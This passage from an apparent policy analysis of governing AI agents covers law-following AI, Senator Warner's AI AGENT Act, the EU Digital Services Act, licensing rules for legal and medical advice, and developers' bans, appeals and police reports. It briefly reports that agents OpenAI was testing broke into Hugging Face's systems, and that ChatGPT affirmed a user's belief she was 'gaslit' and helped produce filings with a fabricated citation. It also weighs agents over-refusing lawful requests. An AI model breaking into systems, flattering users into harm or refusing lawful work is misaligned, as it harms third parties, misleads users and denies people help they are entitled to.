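Legislators could require agents themselves to obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to act illegally even on their principal's orders. They worry mainly about what they call AI henchmen, perfectly loyal agents that would carry out a corrupt official's illegal orders without refusing, leaking or losing their nerve. A corrupt official today needs human subordinates, who may do any of these things because they could go to prison.

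Older proposals for making AI follow the law involved translating statutes into computer code, which works for speed limits but few other laws. O'Keefe and colleagues think this has changed because language models can read laws in ordinary language. They want the law to place duties directly on agents, so that an agent's own actions could be judged legal or illegal. This wouldn't require giving agents any rights. They focus on core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

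An agent that followed only the law would refuse to hack the landlord's email but would collect the public court records and write to the legislator about the housing bill. This leaves the developer much less to decide than a usage policy does, because the legislature has already chosen what to forbid.

Using the law to set an agent's limits would still leave much to decide, because the law is often unclear. In Ohio, a tenant may generally record a phone call without telling the other person, while in California everyone on a confidential call must agree to the recording. If a landlord in California calls a tenant in Ohio, lawyers could argue about which rule applies. An agent that refuses whenever there's doubt would refuse many lawful requests, so the developer would have to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it isn't obvious how that requirement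 applies to software.

Critics also worry about bad laws. An agent that obeyed every law would help a dictator suppress criticism, and even in a democracy people sometimes have good reason to break a minor law. Lazar's imaginary Pre-Emptopolis, where nobody can disobey, is uncomfortable partly for this reason. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid much of this problem by focusing on serious laws and high-stakes uses, but that makes their proposal less relevant to cases like the tenant and the boiler. Determined criminals could also get around the proposal. Riedl and Desai point out that malicious users can obtain models without safety training if they have the hardware and skill to run them.

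The proposal also doesn't protect the landlord's family from a file compiled from public records, because compiling it may be legal. Preventing this would require another rule, and if the legislature doesn't write one, the developer probably will.

### Making the provider loyal to the user

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a law on what an agent's provider owes the user. His AI AGENT Act would let people appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms and would forbid the agent to work against them. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The bill went to the Commerce Committee with Warner as its only sponsor, according to the U.S. Senate's record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

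On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident in support of his package of AI bills (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But this bill would hardly have applied to those agents, because nobody was using them to shop or book hotels.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Providers of agents would first have to register with the FTC. Their agents couldn't benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. They would also have to act with ordinary care, keep real-time records for the user, and not use the user's data for advertising. Providers that violated these duties could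 lose their registration or pay fines, with each affected user counting as a separate violation.

The draft also prevents companies from removing these duties through terms of service or any other form of consent. That would be a large change for the four products in the Loyal Agents survey, none of which promised loyalty. An agent that passed over a cheaper offer because its company had a deal with another seller would break the law, even if the contract allowed it.

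The draft would do less about refusals. It restricts how an agent may "access or manage" a user's affairs, so an agent that quietly toned down the tenant's letter would probably break it, but one that openly declined to write the letter wouldn't be managing anything. The tenant could argue that anyone would reasonably expect an assistant to write to a legislator, and that the ban on lobbying in the terms of service doesn't count. A court might accept this, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to.

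The draft gives third parties very little protection. Users, platforms and agents may complain to the FTC, but third parties such as the landlord's family may not. The draft asks several agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud or mistakes, but it doesn't mention private individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill leaves open who bears the loss when, say, an agent told to book "a good hotel in New York" picks a far more expensive one than the user expected.

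A hobbyist who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so a tenant with an open model on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface.

Law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent is loyal. Current models don't provide a reliable record of why they acted. Users' interests are also hard to determine, since people care about price, quality, status and ethics, sometimes all at once. If the agent buys a more expensive kettle, it may have misjudged the tenant's taste or favoured a partner, and the two can look the same from outside. Goodman thinks Congress could push the industry to develop better auditing if the necessary institutions exist.

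Goodman also worries that a president who controls the FTC could influence which agents stay registered. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Such influence might concern a tenant preparing a case against a federal housing agency.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), makes a broader case for a duty of loyalty. It argues that telling users about conflicts of interest isn't enough, because they can't see the cheaper options an agent passed over. Ordinary agency law is unlikely to help, since courts treat software as a tool and the user doesn't control the developer's conduct closely enough, so Congress would have to create the duty.

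Their duty has at least four parts. Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and wouldn't steer people towards the company's own products or partners in ways that seriously harm users. They would use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. They would also get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. OpenAI's policy also requires human review of high-stakes actions, but makes the user responsible for it.

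Genasci Smith and colleagues propose binding both the company that trained the model and the one that offers the agent. Warner's draft binds whoever operates or offers the agent, so a developer that only supplied the model to another business could remain a shadow principal with no duty to the user. But the Stanford proposal would start with healthcare and finance, so it wouldn't cover the tenant's dispute for some time.

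A duty of loyalty also doesn't specify how the agent should treat the landlord. Lawyers and doctors are the usual models for such a duty, and other rules limit what both may do for a client or patient. A loyalty statute without such limits could make the landlord worse off.

### Limits on the company's own rules

The EU's Digital Services Act instead regulates how online companies apply the rules they write. Under Article 14, an "intermediary service" must explain in plain language how it restricts what users post or store, including any use of algorithms, and must tell users about significant changes. It must also apply its restrictions carefully, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. These requirements are close to what Abiri means by familiarity and what Lazar requires of procedure.

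Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the platform removes their content or suspends their account. Software can't decide the complaint alone. People who reported someone else's content can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the landlord could object to a post about the family. Under Article 21, either of them could then go to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent, at little or no cost. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the user can still go to court.

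The tenant therefore has several ways to challenge Facebook if it deletes the post about the broken boiler, but probably has none of them if an AI assistant refuses to write it. Intermediary services transmit or store information that users provide, while an assistant largely produces its own. Article 14 might still cover the parts of an assistant that store users' files. Articles 20 and 21 cover only platforms that spread users' information to the public, which an agent doesn't do in a private conversation.

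The answer could differ for particular features. A public gallery where people share agents they have built looks much more like a platform, and the Commission's AI Act guidelines recognise that a service covered by the Digital Services Act (DSA) may have an embedded AI model. But treating an assistant as a search engine wouldn't help the tenant much, because Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA don't apply to search engines.

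The EU could extend these articles to assistants. OpenAI could then keep its ban on lobbying, but it would have to explain what the ban covers and let the tenant challenge a refusal. Outside bodies would struggle to review millions of refusals, so lawmakers might limit appeals to account suspensions and refusals that stop someone from using a legal right.

### How statutes go wrong

Statutes are slow to pass and take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some of its main rules won't apply until 2028. The 2026 amendments attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that hadn't set up the necessary authorities. Meanwhile, Anthropic banned letters to legislators and dropped the ban after complaints. Warner proposed a law in 2019 to let people move their data between social networks, but Goodman notes that Congress never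 passed it.

Statutes can also be as vague as any usage policy. Lawyers will argue for years over the meaning of "purely personal" and "reasonably foreseeable harm", although courts eventually publish their interpretations of such phrases.

Companies may also gain influence over how officials apply the laws that regulate them. Warner's draft lets independent bodies certify agents, but excludes any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider. A body funded equally by five large providers would not be excluded. Those providers could disagree about much else and still share an interest in keeping out competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did with teeth whiteners.

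Legislatures can also change their minds. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It would have required companies that used AI in important decisions, including those about housing, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement narrows companies' obligations to transparency and limits consumers' rights, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

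Industry had lobbied against the original law, so the reversal may reflect regulatory capture. Lawmakers may also have been correcting a burdensome law before it did any damage, and the governor had voiced doubts when he signed it. We can't tell which from the reversal alone. But Colorado voters know who changed the law and can vote against them, while nobody outside OpenAI knows who decided to keep the ban on lobbying.

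### What elections and courts add

Elections are a crude way to judge a rule, since few people choose a candidate over one clause about agents. But they give lawmakers a reason to care about people who aren't customers of any AI company, such as the landlord's family, who may have no account with Anthropic but can usually vote.

Courts can strike down a law even when the legislature wants to keep it. In September 2024, California restricted deceptive AI-made election material. A man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of the law because it probably violated the First Amendment. OpenAI's ban on lobbying also restricts political speech, but the tenant can't challenge it under the First Amendment.

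The prospect of review also makes lawmakers give reasons for their laws. In the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, they devoted a recital to why the bans on intimate images and child abuse material are justified limits on free expression and on the freedom to run a business. They noted that the ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented. A judge can test that reasoning against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and annul the law if the reasoning fails.

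A company could publish equally careful reasons, but any outside review of them would last only as long as the company allowed it. Governments can also avoid scrutiny by pressuring a developer without passing a law, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Voters and judges can do much more about a statute, because its text is public and lawmakers had to vote for it.

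## Legal and medical advice from an agent

Every US state restricts who may practise law or medicine, mostly under laws much older than computers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies also have rules about licensed advice. A tenant who asks an agent for help with an eviction may have to deal with both the state's law and the company's policy, which don't always forbid the same things.

### Who may give advice

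*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that Illinois has barred unlicensed people from practising law since the mid-1800s. People who represent themselves are exempt. A tenant can write and file their own answer to an eviction lawsuit, even if they do it badly, but an unlicensed friend who did it for them would break the law. Medical licensing laws similarly bar unlicensed people from diagnosing or treating others. But patients can do less for themselves than litigants can, because they can't write their own prescriptions.

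The rule against unlicensed legal practice was originally meant to protect the client. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the plaintiff's unlicensed agent had signed it, and said the rule protected litigants from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders". That worry is reasonable, because a tenant often can't tell a good legal argument from a bad one until a judge has ruled, and by then may have lost the flat.

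Critics say these laws also protect lawyers' incomes, and history partly supports them. An 1842 law in New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter do so. In the late 1800s lawyers began to face competition from corporations, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers. The ban may have been meant to protect customers, though, since a bank that drafts a customer's will may have its own interests in mind. Whatever the motive, keeping out competitors tends to raise prices, as the Goldfarbs found when only a Virginia lawyer could examine the title to their house.

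Lawyers have had this argument about software before. In 1999 a committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court persuaded a federal judge that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for filling in wills and leases, was unauthorised practice of law. The legislature soon excluded software from the definition, as long as a clear label warns buyers that the product can't replace a lawyer's advice. *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (Berman, 2026) also quotes Lucian Pera, a former chair of the American Bar Association's ethics centre, who thinks AI doesn't practise law at all. In Pera's view, only lawyers may give legal advice, but anyone or anything may give legal information.

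That distinction is hard to maintain if legal advice means applying the law to the facts of someone's situation, because chatbots do this constantly. Damien Riehl, a lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters, asks how regulators could prosecute small legal-technology firms while ignoring the large companies whose models those firms use. The National Center for State Courts argues that the patchwork of state rules is a significant barrier to AI tools that could help people with everyday legal problems, and suggests that states could change the rules to permit vetted tools.

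### What OpenAI changed

In October 2025, OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a suitable professional took part, and gave law and medicine as examples. The wording didn't specify who was providing the advice or to whom. On a strict reading, it covered a tenant who asked ChatGPT about their own eviction.

ChatGPT kept answering legal and medical questions after the policy change. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* told businesses that users could still ask for such advice, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quoted a similar view, that OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. OpenAI said it hadn't changed how its models behaved. But an unenforced ban can still hurt users. If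 the advice was wrong, OpenAI could say that the tenant had broken the contract by asking for it.

Since 20 November 2026 the ban has covered "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice. A tenant who consults ChatGPT about their own case isn't building or offering a tool for others, so this clause no longer applies to them. The new rule is close to the licensing statutes, which restrict helping others but let people help themselves. The change benefits most users, but OpenAI doesn't mention it in the changelog.

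The clause binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI. A tenants' union in Illinois that built an eviction helper on OpenAI's model, but couldn't afford a lawyer to oversee it, would probably break the rule, while ChatGPT could give the same tenants much the same help. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general tool and isn't sold as a housing lawyer. Even so, the rule restricts potential competitors to ChatGPT in providing this kind of help.

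### Anthropic's qualified person

Anthropic requires a qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation to review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The user must also clearly tell the individual that AI was involved. Legal recommendations include telling someone what to do in a specific legal matter, and preparing documents for them to sign or file. Medical ones include diagnosing a condition and advising someone to start, stop or adjust a drug.

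The requirement doesn't apply when Claude explains what a law says or how a treatment works without applying it to the individual's circumstances. It also doesn't apply when Claude explains advice a qualified person has already given, carries out a decision a person has already made, or does research and drafting that isn't itself the final recommendation. These exclusions suit a housing charity with a lawyer on its staff better than a tenant on their own, who mostly wants to know how the law applies to their boiler.

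### Answering an eviction

Suppose the landlord, tired of letters about the boiler, serves an eviction notice and then sues. The tenant has a week to answer and will probably lose by default if they miss the deadline. The tenant uploads the papers and tells the agent to draft a reply and file it on the court's website.

OpenAI's licensed-advice clause doesn't apply, because the tenant is asking for themselves. But its rule on submissions applies, as it did to the complaint to the housing authority, so a human must review the reply before the agent files it. OpenAI doesn't say who that human should be or how carefully they must read. If the tenant can be the reviewer, they can check the names and dates but may not notice that the agent has left out the defence about the heating. In some courts, the tenant would then lose that defence.

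Anthropic's policy is harder to apply. The tenant's reply is a legal document for an individual to file, so it seems to be a high-risk recommendation, and the requirements cover "anyone who uses our products" to make one. Anthropic does not expressly exempt people handling their own cases. Read literally, the policy requires a qualified person to review the draft before the tenant relies on it, even though Claude gives it directly to the tenant. The same reading would forbid people from asking Claude to diagnose their own rash.

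Anthropic probably had in mind people who deliver advice to others. The disclosure rule fits that reading, since a tenant who uses AI doesn't need to be told so. If the rule does cover the tenant, perhaps the tenant could be the qualified person. Tenants need no licence to answer their own lawsuits, but most have no training or experience in housing law. The tenant could also argue that the agent is only carrying out their decision to fight the eviction. That argument would cover filing a finished reply, but not choosing the defences, which is a further decision the agent would be making.

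Either policy would let the agent file the draft if a legal aid lawyer approved it, but the tenant may not find one within a week. Anthropic also treats starting an eviction as high-risk, so a company that uses Claude to decide whom to evict needs a qualified reviewer and must tell the tenants it is using AI. Property companies can get that review more easily, because most landlords who go to court in the United States already have a lawyer, while most of their tenants don't.

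### Nippon Life and the medical lawsuits

People have begun to sue over AI advice, which gives developers a practical reason to restrict it. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers.

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. According to Nippon, she later asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the release she had signed ruled it out. She gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT answered that she had, so she fired her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings, which included a fabricated citation. Daily Journal puts the cost of responding at $300,000. Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million.

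Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The National Law Review points out that a court could decide the abuse-of-process claim without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law. Nippon based the licensing claim on the older Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, but Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations is the more obvious fit.

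OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a statistical tool and "not a 'person'", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports. OpenAI also praised ChatGPT for improving access to justice. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the tool and is responsible for it. The case was still pending in October 2026.

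Kalish thinks OpenAI is relying on two incompatible arguments. Both could be true, since a law library also improves access to justice without intending anything. But unlike a chatbot, a library can't read someone's letters and agree that their lawyer is deceiving them.

Nippon is also an odd party to rely on a licensing law. The Illinois court said in 1841 that the law was meant to protect the litigant, but the litigant here, Dela Torre, isn't the one suing. Nippon may well have been harmed as a third party, but judges can already penalise people who file baseless papers. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as one about product design and whether developers build systems that can cross from legal information into legal practice. If Nippon wins, OpenAI will have a strong reason to make ChatGPT refuse such requests, and tenants with good defences could lose its help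 too.

In the medical lawsuits, the alleged victims are the people who took the advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after her death. They claim that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine by designing a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

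Anthropic's definition of medical advice clearly covers a tapering schedule. OpenAI's new clause on licensed advice doesn't stop patients from asking for their own. The freedom to seek such advice helps a tenant answer a lawsuit, but if the parents are right, it can be fatal to someone adjusting their own medication.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing whether it can safely relax a licensing rule. A 2024 statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator agree not to enforce certain requirements against one company for a limited time (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

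On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. The AI can choose from eight creams and other topical medicines but can't prescribe pills.

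Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent doctors do this.
2. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. To reach this stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have stopped.
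3. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

If a patient has a severe reaction, the system returns to full review of prescriptions before they are issued. A licensed doctor's name stays on every prescription, and patients can still sue for malpractice.

Utah handled an earlier pilot less smoothly. The state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, and in April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

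Most of the signers were doctors, who earn money from work the AI might replace. They may still have been right about safety. The state later removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Nolla met the board before getting approval, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. In Utah, doctors advise but state officials decide, unlike in North Carolina, where the dentists themselves had decided who could whiten teeth.

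Utah also publishes its agreements and reports on them to the legislature each year. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that AI can meet the standards for practising medicine on its own. The pilot should produce some evidence on whether it can, at least for acne. OpenAI published no comparable evidence when it narrowed its rule on licensed advice.

### Enforcing a licensing law or going beyond it

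A developer that forbids only what a licensing law forbids can fairly claim some of the legislature's authority. OpenAI comes close, because its clause covers only advice "that requires a license". What the clause forbids should therefore depend on local law, and should shrink if lawmakers narrow the licensing rule. A tenants' union in Texas could argue that its eviction helper needs no licence if it carries the right disclaimer. In England anyone may give general legal advice, but only some people may conduct a court case for someone else.

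Some legislatures have made the rules for therapy stricter. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that bars AI from providing therapy independently, according to EIN Presswire's *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*. A developer that stopped a business from selling an AI therapist there would have clear public backing.

Anthropic depends less on licensing law because it defines legal and medical recommendations itself. Its rule requires a qualified reviewer even in Texas or England, so it requires more expertise than the law does there. But the reviewer needs a licence only where the law requires one, and in England an experienced housing adviser could often do the job instead of a lawyer. The extra requirement is sensible, since bad advice can lead to someone losing their home. That makes the rule better, but the part that goes beyond the law still doesn't have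 the legislature's authority.

Refusing to help people with their own legal cases would be the clearest overreach. Licensing laws exempt these people, and many of them use an agent because they can't afford a lawyer. If the agent refused, some would have to hire a lawyer and others might get no advice at all. The developer would be extending lawyers' monopoly to work that the law leaves open to everyone.

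A developer's policy can also become stricter than the law when a state relaxes its rules. If Nolla's app ran on Claude, its second stage would seem to break Anthropic's policy, because doctors would review the prescriptions only after the AI had issued them. Anthropic might have good medical reasons to require earlier review, but it couldn't justify the requirement by citing Utah's licensing law.

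## Suspended accounts and reports to the police

A state that accuses someone of practising law without a licence has to prove it in court, but an AI company that suspects a user of breaking its usage policy can close the account first and consider objections afterwards. Occasionally it also gives the user's messages to the police. A carefully worded policy does little to help a user whom the company wrongly bans or reports, so accountability depends largely on how the company enforces its rules and who can check its decisions.

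### From automatic flag to appeal

Suppose the tenant, in their seventh week without heating, tells the agent they're going to burn down the landlord's house. Anthropic and OpenAI use software to scan conversations for possible violations, and staff review some of what it flags.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team can then warn the user, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. The usage policy doesn't require a warning first. Under the policy, running into an automatic block isn't in itself a violation, which is fair because filters sometimes stop harmless requests.

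A banned user can log in and fill in an appeal form. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the Safeguards Team, which closes accounts, also handles the appeals. The company promises to reply as soon as it can. Banned users can still export their data, so the tenant would keep the letters to the landlord after the agent stopped working.

OpenAI's process is similar, judging by a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In the case she described, an automated system flagged an account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's terms let users appeal a suspension through its support team.

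Neither company's appeal amounts to what Abiri calls contestation, which requires an impartial reviewer and a published deadline.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so staff are unlikely to have read the conversations behind most of the bans. The table also includes figures for two earlier half-years, taken from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for late 2025.

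| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic published the figures without explaining that change or the eightfold rise in bans. Its software may have started making more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the change is good or bad for users.

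The 10.6% figure covers only appealed bans, and the share of all bans that were wrong could be quite different, because very few banned users appeal and those who do aren't typical. Somebody running 500 fake accounts has little reason to appeal, while somebody wrongly banned from a free account may just switch to ChatGPT. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones.

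Even that range holds only if the reviewers decided every appeal correctly. When Anthropic's staff wrongly reject an appeal, the ban still counts as correct in the statistics. Anthropic may have reversed some bans to give users a second chance or because they provided new information. The bans also include closures of accounts that people opened from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

No AI Lockout complains that users often get only a form and no reply, and that a public post can sometimes get a company's attention. A campaign naturally collects the worst stories, but Anthropic's totals don't show whether those stories are unusual.

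Anthropic could find out how often it bans people wrongly by having outsiders review a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. A sample of 2,000 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within a percentage point or two. If the outsiders also reviewed some accounts that the software flagged but staff left open, they could estimate how many dangerous users the company was missing.

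At least Anthropic publishes totals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, five of them about usage policies. Anthropic met all five and OpenAI met three, while the average developer met 69%. Two of the five cover who may use a company's models and for what, and every company disclosed both. The other three cover enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and differences between regions. OpenAI met only one of these, so it must have missed at least one of the two on enforcement.

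A company could get all five points and still treat its users unfairly, for example by giving banned users no reasons and no appeal. Earlier editions of the index had indicators on the justification of enforcement decisions and on appeals, but Wan and colleagues replaced them with the ones on statistics and regional differences. None of the 100 indicators specifically measures how often a company reports its users to the police.

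### When a developer contacts the authorities

US law requires online providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Congress chose what providers must report and to whom. No similar federal duty covers threats of violence, and developers set their own thresholds for reporting those.

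Anthropic has published more than one threshold for disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* says that the company's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property. Anthropic's report on government requests mentions only danger of death or serious physical injury. If the tenant threatened to burn down the landlord's house while it was empty, that might meet the first standard but not the second.

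The narrower wording closely follows an exception in the federal Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages. Courts have hardly begun to decide whether the Act covers conversations with an AI.

Anthropic received no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that this count excludes reports the company makes on its own initiative. The public therefore can't see how often Anthropic gives users' messages to the police without being asked.

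### The account OpenAI banned in 2025

The German broadcaster DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The software had flagged conversations describing violent scenarios, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it isn't a neutral source, but OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral to the police.

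OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that the account didn't meet it. It also worried that reporting users too readily could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

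The threshold resembled an existing legal test. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court considered whether a danger was clear, serious and imminent before it let a psychiatrist reveal what a lawyer's client had told him in confidence. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February and later called it "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote to them with a list of changes, some of which OpenAI had made before it. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under these criteria.

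At the ministers' request, OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact. It promised to get better at spotting banned users who return. OpenAI had discovered after the attack that the attacker had opened a second account.

O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter. If OpenAI had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have found this one in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review.

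The ministers got the new promises by pressuring OpenAI, which is quicker than passing a law. But OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria before it met them, and it can change the criteria again. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police.

### The messages Anthropic reported in 2026

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. Twenty hours later she allegedly wrote that she had got a new gun that day. These details come from *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), which draws on coverage of the arrest report.

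Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it to law enforcement, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. She told them she used Claude as a kind of diary. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* says she reportedly denied that she really intended to attack.

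Court records list a felony charge, dated 30 September, for making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. Dellinger puts the maximum penalty at 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The woman has a public defender, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. News outlets don't appear to have reported an outcome.

The Florida statute behind the charge covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as McArthur (2022) quotes it in *Felony or free speech*. A private paper diary wouldn't normally qualify. Another person could view these messages largely because Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations, so the company's monitoring may have supplied part of the offence. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors will probably also have to show that the woman was reckless, meaning that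 she knew others might well take her words as a threat and sent them anyway. That could be hard to show if she thought nobody was reading her messages.

A detective who wanted to read someone's private chats would normally need a warrant or other legal process. Anthropic volunteered the messages, so it needed no court order. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to private companies acting on their own. Anthropic also had not promised her the confidentiality that a therapist or lawyer would have owed her.

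A company cannot control what the police do after it reports someone. McArthur found that officers in the same county had used this statute to arrest at least two dozen children between the start of 2020 and late 2022. The officers who get a report may be considering a felony charge even if the reviewer in San Francisco imagined a welfare check.

### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI did not report a user who went on to kill eight people, while Anthropic reported one who may never have meant to hurt anyone. We don't know that the Florida report was a mistake, since a reviewer ought to take a threat seriously when news of a gun follows it. But if the woman was only venting, she is facing prison for something she wrote in what she thought of as a diary.

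The alleged Florida messages contained a target, a method and a time, so they would probably have met even the strict test that OpenAI later relaxed. OpenAI judged that the Tumbler Ridge account showed no imminent planning. Specific detail is therefore a poor guide to who is dangerous. Angry people can write detailed threats without meaning to act on them, and people who are planning violence may not type their plans.

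Lowering the threshold brings in many more false alarms because real attackers are rare. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. If the company catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users, the police will get about 5,045 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred will concern a real plan. That might still be worthwhile if each report led to a polite visit from the police, but it's much harder to defend if many lead to arrests.

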